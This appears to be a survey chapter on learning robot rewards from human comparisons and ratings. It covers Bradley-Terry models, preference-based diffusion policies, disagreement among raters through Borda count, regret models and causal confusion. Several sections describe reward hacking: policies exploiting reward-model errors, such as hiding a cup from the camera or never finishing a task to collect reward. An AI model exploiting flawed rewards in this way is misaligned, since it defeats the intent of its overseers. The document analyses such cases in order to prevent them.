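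This turns policy training into ordinary imitation, which is much easier to run with large networks. However, the network has to extrapolate if it is given a target score of 15 when no recorded trip scored above 10. The score of a whole trip can also reflect luck. If a clumsy movement happened not to spill anything, the policy will learn to associate that movement with a high score.

### Training directly on comparisons

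The policy can also learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) argued that the usual trial-and-error training on a learned reward is often unstable, and that people may not judge clips by the sum of their rewards. For example, suppose a robot gets one point for reaching a door and nothing otherwise. Two clips that end before it gets there both total zero, but a person will prefer the one in which it walks towards the door.

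Hejna and colleagues instead assume that people judge how close each action is to the best one available. The optimal advantage $A^*$ measures this. In a form of reinforcement learning that also gives the policy credit for keeping its actions varied, the optimal advantage has a simple connection to the optimal policy:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. The method puts the policy's own log-probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of rewards. Let $L(\sigma)$ be the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in a segment, usually with less weight on later steps. Then

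$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (L(\sigma^1) - L(\sigma^2))}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and sums of −2 and −3, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first segment is 73%. Training raises the policy's probability of taking the actions in the chosen segments relative to those in the rejected ones.

This formula again depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they fall to −12 and −13, the prediction is still 73%, but the policy now seldom takes the actions in either segment and may do something that appears nowhere in the data. Hejna and colleagues first trained the policy by imitation and then fine-tuned it on comparisons.

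On simulated manipulation tasks with camera images, Contrastive Preference Learning matched earlier reinforcement learning approaches, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter as many parameters. When trained on more comparisons, it did better than the alternatives on five of six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) repeats both objections to the usual method and presents Contrastive Preference Learning as the answer.

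### Folding clothes in a preferred style

Current work applies related methods to diffusion policies, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a sequence of robot actions remains. The exact probability of an action under such a policy is hard to compute, so training uses the error in noise removal instead. The new policy should have a smaller error than a frozen reference policy on preferred demonstrations and a larger error on rejected ones.

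Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, tested four methods of this kind on real robot arms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs. Relative preference optimisation (RPO) also uses pairs but gives more weight to those with similar camera images. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each demonstration. Their own method, RKO, combines KTO's labels with RPO's weighting by similarity.

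The robots folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three styles. For each style, the researchers used 60 demonstrations of the preferred fold and 60 of a different one. They trained the reference policy on 100 demonstrations of the remaining style. Each policy made ten attempts, and each attempt earned points for correct steps, up to 1 for a complete fold. The table gives the average score across the nine tasks.

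| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred demonstrations | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.55 |
| RPO | 0.61 |
| KTO | 0.66 |
| RKO | 0.69 |

RKO had the best score on four tasks, KTO on three and RPO on two. DPO beat plain imitation on only five of the nine tasks and was slightly worse on average, although Moletta and colleagues conclude that preference methods consistently beat plain imitation. Scores varied a lot between attempts, so the small gap between RKO and KTO may be due to chance. In a further analysis that counted a score of at least 0.75 as success, the probability that RKO was better than plain imitation was 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves.

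The rejected demonstrations are competent folds in the wrong style. The researchers labelled them by style, without asking anyone to compare two attempts and choose the better one. The results therefore show that examples of unwanted behaviour can help a robot adopt a style, but they do not show how well the methods handle hesitant or inconsistent human choices. The plain imitation policy also had less data because its training excluded the rejected folds.

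### Peeling with a knife

Peeling is a good test for human judgement because a robot can remove the skin and still do a poor job, with peel that is too thick or comes off in short, ragged pieces. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) fixed a knife to a robot arm equipped with a force sensor and two cameras. They recorded 50 demonstrations on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, each showing a single stroke, and trained diffusion policies to imitate them.

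To improve the apple and potato policies, one expert labelled the demonstrations. For each short piece of a stroke, the expert put the peel's thickness into one of six categories. The expert also rated the whole stroke from 0 to 9 for its length, smoothness and general appearance. Lookup tables turned both labels into numbers between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum combined them. For apples, thickness counted for 85% of the reward and the rating for 15%. A slightly thick piece (0.8) of an otherwise excellent peel (1.0) therefore had a reward of 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.83. If the thickness was unacceptable, the rating didn't count.

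A reward model learned to predict these numbers. On held-out demonstrations, it ranked pairs as the expert did more than 90% of the time. The researchers then froze the imitation policy and trained a small second network to correct its actions, using weighted imitation so that the best moments in the demonstrations counted most. The robot made no new attempts during this stage.

The table gives the results of five trials per policy. Average scores use the expert's scale from 0 to 9, and any score above 3 counts as a success.

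| Policy | Apple: success | Apple: score | Potato: success | Potato: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Corrected with thickness labels | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Corrected with whole-stroke ratings | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Corrected with both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

With so few trials, the success rates are uncertain. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, and three out of five with a rate as high as 88%. The rise in average scores is more informative, particularly for apples, where the average nearly doubled. But the reward and the final test use the same scale, so the study doesn't show whether other people would prefer the new peels.

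The whole-stroke rating did badly on its own, perhaps because it gives the same reward to every moment of a stroke, including the mistakes. An overall comparison of two full trajectories has the same limitation, and a few hundred strokes may be too few for a reward model to learn which moments mattered. Lin and colleagues used ratings rather than pairwise choices, so their experiment is evidence that human judgements of quality can improve a real robot, but it doesn't test whether comparisons are the best way to collect those judgements. They suggest rewards based on rankings as future work.

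### Success and time as the reward

The main alternative is to record whether each attempt succeeded and how long it took. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used this signal in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The robot loses one point for every step and many more if the attempt fails, so a high return means a fast success.

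A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished, so the researchers can judge individual actions even though people label only the whole attempt. Suppose the network predicts 300 remaining steps and, after the robot has taken 50 more, predicts 200. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so its actions have an advantage of 50. If the second prediction is 280 instead, the advantage is −30.

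Amin and colleagues use a variant of the reward-conditioned policy, citing 2019 papers by Schmidhuber and by Kumar, Peng and Levine. During training, the policy receives a short text that labels the advantage of each recorded action as positive if it is above a threshold and negative if it is below. The policy learns from both kinds of action, and at run time it is always given the positive text. The researchers label human corrections as positive because they assume that an expert who takes over acts well.

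The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. The final model more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. Successful box assemblies per hour also doubled after two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which a person could step in. The researchers also used the same data for weighted imitation and a standard on-policy algorithm, but neither performed nearly as well on a simpler laundry task.

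This method still takes a lot of human work to label the attempts, reset the scene, correct mistakes and judge quality. Raters checked several aspects of each attempt, and the researchers combined the answers into a single success label. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. If people can describe a defect clearly, they can count it as a failure and train the robot to avoid it.

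### What comparisons add

A success label can't rank two attempts that both pass. Suppose two trips with the cup each take ten seconds and spill nothing, but on one the arm jerks past the person's elbow. A reward based on success and time scores both trips equally, while a person comparing them can choose the calmer one. A time penalty can also favour the worse trip. At ten steps per second and one point per step, a 4-second trip that spills 30 millilitres loses about 40 points, and a clean 10-second trip loses about 100. The faster trip gets the higher reward unless the rater counts the spill as a failure, which requires deciding how many millilitres are too many.

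Comparisons are most useful when quality varies by degree and is hard to define. Before correction, the potato-peeling policy already succeeded in four out of five trials, but its average score was 5.9, so the peels could still be much better. A success label doesn't distinguish a peel rated 4 from one rated 9.

But a comparison can have a winner even if the robot drops the cup on both trips. Success labels set a minimum standard, so it makes sense to use them to rule out failures and to use comparisons to rank the remaining trips. Amin and colleagues and Lin and colleagues worked on different tasks with different robots, and neither group tried the other's reward, so we can't tell from their results which signal is better for a given amount of human effort.

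### How a policy exploits a wrong score

A policy trained for high scores will also learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Suppose the model judges spills from a camera image and gives the highest score whenever the arm hides the cup from the camera. A policy that hides the cup by accident will get a high score and learn to do it again. Liang and colleagues saw something similar when RoboReward gave high scores for picking up the wrong object.

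The penalty for moving away from recorded behaviour limits this. Suppose the reference policy hides the cup 0.1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly gives that action an advantage of 5 over the usual one. Under the formula for stored data, the new policy hides the cup 13% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. A weaker penalty also makes real improvements faster. In the earlier example, the careful action rises from 45% to 86%. The algorithm uses only the score, so it can't distinguish real improvements from reward errors. Lin and colleagues limit changes in a similar way by freezing the original peeling policy and penalising large corrections to it.

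New human answers can correct errors in the reward. In a test of PEBBLE, a simulated two-legged robot earned the maximum hand-written reward while walking on only one leg. When trained on 200 human answers instead, it learned to walk on both. This works for a learned score only if people keep answering as the policy changes. They can still miss bad behavior that the recording doesn't show, such as spilling water behind the arm.

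To find such errors before training, researchers can search for behaviour that scores well but fails the task. Wan and colleagues list this as one of three ways to test a score, alongside its agreement with human labels and the performance of policies trained on it. High agreement on a fixed set of recordings is weaker evidence, because the policy may produce behaviour that the set doesn't contain.

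## What does a single overall score assume about people's judgements?

A single score can reproduce a person's choices only if the person can rank any two behaviours and the rankings never go in a circle. The person must also weigh attributes such as speed and care the same way from one day to the next, and if several people answer, they must all weigh them alike. Most reward models add up rewards over the steps of a clip, which also assumes that people judge the clip by that total.

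### When one score loses nothing

Suppose a rater judges trips with the cup by speed, care and distance from the person, always weighting them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The hasty trip from the earlier table scored 9, 3 and 4, for a total of 5.1. The clean ten-second trip (5, 9 and 6) totals 6.9, and the trip that stays furthest from the person (4, 7 and 8) totals 6.4. These totals reproduce every choice the rater would make among the three trips, and the same formula covers any other trip. With enough overall comparisons, a reward model could learn the totals without anyone naming an attribute.

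The rule doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Someone else might judge each trip by its worst attribute, which gives scores of 3, 5 and 4. A third person might compare trips on care and use speed only to break ties. If both attributes have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the single score 11 × care + speed reproduces that person's choices too.

Any ranking of a finite set of trips can become a single score if it covers every pair and contains no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The worst trip gets 1, the next worst gets 2, and so on. A person's reasons can therefore be arbitrarily complicated, as long as they lead to one consistent order.

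### Can people rank every pair?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must be like for a reward to represent them. They start with completeness, which requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference means judging the options equally good, which is different from having no preference at all. As an example of having no preference, Bowling and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that are hard to compare, such as justice and mercy.

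A small improvement can show whether someone who can't choose between two trips finds them equally good. Suppose a person can't choose between the hasty trip, which spills 30 millilitres, and the clean one. If they find the two equally good, they should prefer a hasty trip that spills only 29 millilitres to the clean trip. If they still can't choose, they didn't find the original trips equally good. No set of scores fits these answers, because the improved trip has to score higher than the original hasty trip while both score the same as the clean one.

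Some reward models treat "incomparable" as a separate answer. Christiano and colleagues dropped such answers, but the reward model still ranks the pair. It gives each trip a number based on other comparisons, and the policy trains on the difference between the two numbers.

### Can rankings go in a circle?

The next condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A simple way of judging can break this rule. Here are three new trips, with scores from 1 to 3.

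| Trip | Speed | Care | Distance from person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A single overall score cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a person compares trips A, B and C on speed, care and distance, and prefers whichever trip in a pair is better on more of these attributes. A beats B on speed and care, B beats C on speed and distance, and C beats A on care and distance. A single score would have to be higher for A than for B, higher for B than for C, and higher for C than for A, which is impossible.

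If the person always gives these answers and is asked each question equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the three trips equal scores. It then predicts a 50% chance for every pair and has a loss of 0.69 per answer, the same as guessing. Someone who thought all three trips were equally good would produce the same scores, so we can't tell from the fitted model whether a person has three firm preferences or none.

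Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve circular preferences. They have a point, since whichever trip a robot made, this person would prefer another. On this view, the circle is a mistake, and a reward model should remove it.

But a circle can also come from pooling the answers of several people who are each consistent. Suppose one rater judges only by speed and ranks the trips A, B, C from best to worst. A second judges only by care and ranks them C, A, B, and a third judges only by distance and ranks them B, C, A. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a circle.

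### How much better is one trip than another?

A robot chooses a policy, which may lead to any of several trips. If a fast policy usually delivers the cup in four seconds but sometimes drops it, the robot has to weigh the time saved against the risk. A ranking of the trips isn't enough for this, because it doesn't show how much better one trip is than another.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard solution. They considered preferences over gambles, whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and added two conditions to completeness and transitivity.

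Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which one is better. Someone who prefers the clean trip to the hasty one should also prefer a 50% chance of the clean trip to a 50% chance of the hasty one, if the other 50% is a dropped cup in both cases.

Continuity requires a break-even level of risk. If someone prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to an injury, there must be some chance of injury at which they would be indifferent between the slow delivery and a gamble that ends in either the fast delivery or the injury. Someone who would accept no risk of injury, however small, to save a few seconds violates this condition.

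Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If a gamble leads to trajectory $h_i$ with probability $p_i$, its utility is

$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i).$$

The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, so the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are fixed.

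However, people who compare recordings rank outcomes rather than gambles. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one with a 50% chance of losing 10 points and a 50% chance of a win. The risky action is better if the win is worth 11 points and worse if the win is worth 9. But someone who always picks the better outcome will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so we can't tell from their answers which action the robot should take.

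The Bradley-Terry model gets around this by using people's mistakes. It predicts that a person will wrongly choose the safe result over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100. No realistic dataset could measure this difference. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, people would choose the wins 75% and 71% of the time, a difference that is easier to measure. So when people answer more reliably, their answers give less information about how much better one outcome is than another.

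### Does one trade-off hold in every situation?

The weight a person gives each attribute can change. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry.

The same could happen with the cup. Suppose a person normally gives speed and care equal weight, so they prefer the clean trip to the hasty one. When they are in a hurry, they give speed a weight of 0.8 and prefer the hasty trip. If they are in a hurry 30% of the time, they will choose the clean trip in 70% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a gap of 0.85 between the scores and treats the other 30% as errors, even though the person chose the trip they clearly preferred every time. A robot trained on the fitted score will always make the clean trip, even when the person is in a hurry and prefers the hasty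 one.

One score could still work if the reward model's input included the time of the person's next appointment. The model could then score the hasty trip higher on days when the person is in a hurry and lower on other days. A single score therefore assumes that the input contains everything that changes the trade-off. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input. Their examples include the date, the rater's identity and the instructions the rater received.

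### What does the score mean when raters disagree?

When several people answer, the rater's identity is usually hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual reward model then orders options by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the eighteenth century. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer option $a$ to option $b$, and there are $n$ options, the Borda count of $a$ is its average share against the others:

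$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The theorem assumes unlimited answers, with every pair shown equally often, and a model that can give each option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on language models, gives a short proof and traces the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. If an option wins more often than the model predicts, training raises its score. The scores stop changing when each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the option with the higher Borda count ends up with the higher score.

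For example, suppose 60% of people rank three trips A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against both B and C, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.7. C gets 40% against A and none against B, so its count is 0.2. B comes first, although most people prefer A to B.

The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these answers are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The table compares the model's predictions with the actual answers.

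| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about every pair, and it gets the winner wrong for A and B. More data wouldn't help, because these scores are already the best fit to an unlimited number of answers.

B may still be the right choice. Forty per cent of people think A is the worst of the three trips, while nobody thinks B is. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours options that are broadly acceptable over those with strong support and strong opposition. This seems sensible for a robot that works around many people, although critics say the rule favours bland compromises.

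The result's dependence on C is harder to defend. If the researchers had never recorded C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%, even though nobody prefers C to B. In robot learning, the recordings usually come from whatever policy is training at the time. A batch of poor attempts can therefore change which of two good attempts gets the higher score, even if nobody changes their mind about those two.

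Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% who like A pretend to rank the trips A, C, B, B's Borda count falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5. A's stays at 0.6, so A wins. Researchers can unintentionally change the winner by having several people judge each pair and keeping only the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first.

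Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and find it slightly annoying to read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, even though the minority who need it would benefit greatly. A robot that passes close to people could have the same problem if most of them mildly prefer the quicker route and a few find it frightening.

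If people had given numerical ratings on a common scale, the model could have learned each option's average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited answers. They also show that the usual method does recover it when the hidden context affects every option independently and to the same degree. This condition is plausible for random lapses of attention. It is less plausible for a trip that divides people, because opinions vary much more about that trip than about other trips.

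### Learning the disagreement

One reply is to learn a range of scores for each option. In the distributional reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, option $a$ has a mean score $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$. The probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread shows that people disagree about the option. Another version replaces the normal distribution with a set of probabilities for evenly spaced scores.

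They tested both versions on comparisons of chatbot replies. Some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the reward model had no information about which question each rater had answered. The version with a mean and a spread detected the mixture. Differences between the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness, but 53% when it trained on both.

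The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of answer scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The version with evenly spaced scores did so for 32.1% when the researchers judged each reply by its average score, but for only 13.4% when they used the bottom of its range of scores. This version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

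A robot could use the same approach to avoid trips that some people strongly dislike. But a range doesn't show who dislikes a trip or why. The formula also treats the scores of the two options as independent, even though the same person judges both.

Myers and colleagues instead learn several reward functions from the same data. In their example, a robot must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one is for cooked meals, and the bottom one has plenty of room but is for toys. People may disagree about the best shelf, and one reward fitted to all their answers may suit nobody. Myers and colleagues assume that each answer comes from one of $M$ reward functions, each a weighted sum of features, and they estimate the weights and how often each function applies.

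Pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to show how people rank the options. Suppose half of the answers come from people who rank three trips A, B, C and half from people who rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because B is always in the middle in the first case and A in the second.

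Myers and colleagues therefore ask people to rank several trajectories at once. Each ranking counts as a series of choices: the person picks the best of the set, then the best of the rest, and so on. With $K$ trajectories in each ranking, theory guarantees that up to

$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

reward functions can be told apart, except in special cases. By this formula, two reward functions require rankings of six trajectories, and six require rankings of eight. This is far more work than choosing between two clips, although fewer may be enough in practice. Myers and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lunar lander and on a real Fetch robot, and report that it learned several rewards efficiently.

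Another way to separate the rewards is to keep track of who gave each answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, do this with a method called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward for each. They argue that a single policy for everyone would neglect minorities, while one policy per person would be hard to certify. In the United States, for example, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are regulated devices that require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation.

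PREC first trains a network on everyone's recordings, without any human labels, to predict how each action changes the robot's state. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their labels and retraining each reward model, mainly on its own users' labels. Other users' labels count a little, so that a reward model with only a few users doesn't overfit. The designer chooses the number of reward models in advance.

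Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, each of whom gave 50 or 100 labels. They measured satisfaction as the average over all users, the average over the least satisfied 30%, and a geometric mean that penalises inequality. When the labels contained no errors, policies from three or five groups did better on all three measures than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. This mostly remained true when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. The least satisfied users could still be badly off, as on the four-legged robot, where satisfaction averaged 0.47 out of 1 across all users but 0.17 for the bottom 30%.

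The scripted users labelled single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. Each user judged clips by a fixed weighted sum of three attributes. The experiment therefore tests disagreement between people while every other assumption holds. Myers and colleagues point out that real users may not stay in one group, since a timid driver can be in a hurry.

### Do people add up the steps?

Knox and colleagues argue that people judge clips by regret rather than by summed reward. Regret measures how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. Contrastive Preference Learning is based on the same idea.

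Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big].$$

Suppose a robot is six steps from its goal and loses one point for every step, so $V^*(s_0) = -6$. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal. Its summed reward is −2, and it will lose 4 more points over the remaining four steps, so the regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. In another clip, it takes two steps in the wrong direction. Its summed reward is again −2, but the goal is now eight steps away, so the regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. If people judge by summed reward, each clip has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they judge by regret, the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal has a 98% chance.

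Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people. Their subjects learned to drive a van around a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface. The subjects then compared pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred to hit a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

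Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Neither model predicted individual choices well. The difference also appeared in a more direct test, in which people still tended to choose the clip that left the van in a better position when the gap in summed reward between two clips was the same.

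The researchers also used the answers to learn reward functions for the van. With about 180 or more answers, both models led to near-optimal driving. With fewer than 100, the regret model did so more often. The subjects in this experiment knew the true rewards, which made it possible to calculate regret. In most robot tasks, researchers don't know the reward and are trying to learn it.

The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good action. Someone who has never used a robot arm may not know whether a better grasp was possible. When luck affects the outcome, the model favours good decisions even if they turn out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the wording of the question affect which they choose.

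*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but a model assumes they judge by summed reward. The function that fits their answers is then each action's optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. A robot that maximises the sum of these numbers would still choose the best actions. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't rule out an extra constant at each step. If the fitted function gives the best action 1 instead of 0, the robot can collect more reward by never finishing the task. Even if people do judge by summed reward, the constant is unknown. Knox and colleagues report that the summed-reward model did disastrously in tasks that end at a goal unless they corrected for it.

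Some preferences can't be expressed as a sum of rewards for individual steps. Suppose a person wants the arm to keep an even pace, so they prefer two fast steps to a fast step followed by a slow one. If they were adding up rewards, a fast step would have to be worth more than a slow one. But they also prefer two slow steps to a slow step followed by a fast one, so a slow step would have to be worth more.

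Bowling and colleagues state the condition that rules out such cases. If the same step $t$ comes before two different trajectories, the difference in their value may shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$, but the order can't reverse. Together with the four earlier conditions, this is both necessary and sufficient for a reward that depends only on the current step, with

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

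where $t \cdot h$ is the trajectory $h$ with step $t$ added at the beginning. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no such reward and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether one exists. For the even pace, the engineer can include the arm's previous speed in the state or, as Bıyık suggests, score the trajectory as a whole.

Asking about separate attributes wouldn't solve these problems by itself. People may also use regret to judge how careful the robot is in a clip, and an attribute score that adds up rewards makes the same assumption as an overall score.

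### Is one number enough in principle?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, by which they meant a single number. They argued that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising it also covers the special cases. A robot with separate scores must still choose one trip, which supports their view.

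Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted sum can't select every good compromise. Suppose three trips have these scores for speed and care: 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10. All three are on the Pareto front. But with any weights that add up to 1, the middle trip totals 4 and at least one of the others totals 5 or more, so a person who wants the middle trip can't get it by adjusting the weights. This is a good argument against weighted sums but not against single scores in general, since scoring each trip by its worse attribute would select the middle one.

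Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, in which no gain in speed can make up for any loss of care. If both attributes are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × care + speed produces this ranking. If both vary continuously, no single score can represent it. It is doubtful that this matters in practice, because cameras and measuring jugs have limited precision.

Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals matters more for robots. A robot that has learned only an overall score has no basis for adapting when its owner starts to care more about speed. With separate scores, it can learn about several trade-offs in advance and switch between them as soon as the weights change. Vamplew and colleagues also reverse the claim about generality, arguing that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards.

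Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express more goals than a single reward can, but note that the extra goals break at least one of their five conditions. For example, a household might want the highest average speed, provided that the average spill is no more than 10 millilitres.

| Policy | Speed | Average spill |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 | 10 ml |
| Fast | 9 | 20 ml |
| Slow | 3 | 0 ml |

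The household prefers the moderate policy to the fast one, which spills too much. Suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the robot uses the slow policy instead. Mixing moderate with slow gives a speed of 4 and a spill of 5 millilitres on average. Mixing fast with slow gives a speed of 6 and a spill of 10 millilitres on average, which is within the limit, so the household now prefers this mix. Mixing both policies with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

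Bowling and colleagues define a goal in a way that excludes such a rule. But engineers often use limits of this kind, and the household can reasonably want one. An engineer who insists on one score would have to replace the limit with a penalty per millilitre and find a penalty that gives an acceptable result.

Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to evidence that people are often irrational. They distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person with inconsistent habits can still have a goal that one reward represents. This is a fair defence of reward as a way to write down a goal. It helps less when the reward has to be learned from people's choices, because those choices are then the only evidence of the goal. The theorem guarantees a score for any goal that meets the conditions, but pooled answers from people who want different things may not reflect any single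 goal.

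## Can the reasons behind an overall choice be recovered?

The reasons behind an overall choice can be recovered only in part. Suppose a person prefers a trip on which the arm moves slowly and keeps the cup level. They may have chosen it for the slow pace, the level cup or something else in the recording, and a reward model can fit the choice using any of these. If people can also answer that two trips are incomparable, their answers can in theory reveal two separate attributes, but not three. Researchers have also asked people for their reasons. In simulation, this helps a reward model pick out the right feature, although the model still produces a single score.

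### Learning the wrong reason

Suppose a person wants a robot to pick up a box big enough to hold toys. In every pair of recordings, the robot picks up a large red box in one and a small blue box in the other, and the person always chooses the recording with the large box. A reward model can fit all of these answers by scoring red above blue, but a robot using that model will later pick up a small red box instead of a large blue one. This example comes from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that reward models often rely on features that merely accompany the behaviour people prefer, which researchers call causal confusion.

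Hwang and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated arm and two cubes of different sizes. In each pair of trajectories, the arm handled the larger cube in one and the smaller cube in the other, and a program always marked the one with the larger cube as preferred. The larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the pushing and placing tasks. The researchers trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on camera images for each task and then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the model gave the higher score to the correct trajectory, averaged over three training runs.

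| Task | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% |

The model for the pulling task was right only 5% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. It almost always scored the smaller cube higher, so it had learned colour instead of size. Accuracy fell less when the model received numerical measurements of the scene instead of images, dropping to 87% for pulling.

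Another test used background colour as the misleading feature. In a pushing task, the preferred trajectories had a blue background and the rejected ones had a grey background. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the standard reward model was right only 23% of the time.

Researchers usually check a reward model by testing it on held-out comparisons. If red and large also go together in those comparisons, accuracy will be high even if the model rewards the wrong attribute. Collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't help either. To separate color from size, some pairs have to include a large blue box or a small red one.

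Hwang and colleagues deliberately made colour and size perfectly correlated, and in ordinary data the link would usually be weaker. But attributes that people do care about are often correlated too. If every careful trip with the cup is also slow, a reward model trained on overall choices can't separate a preference for care from a preference for slowness, and it may reward the robot for moving needlessly slowly.

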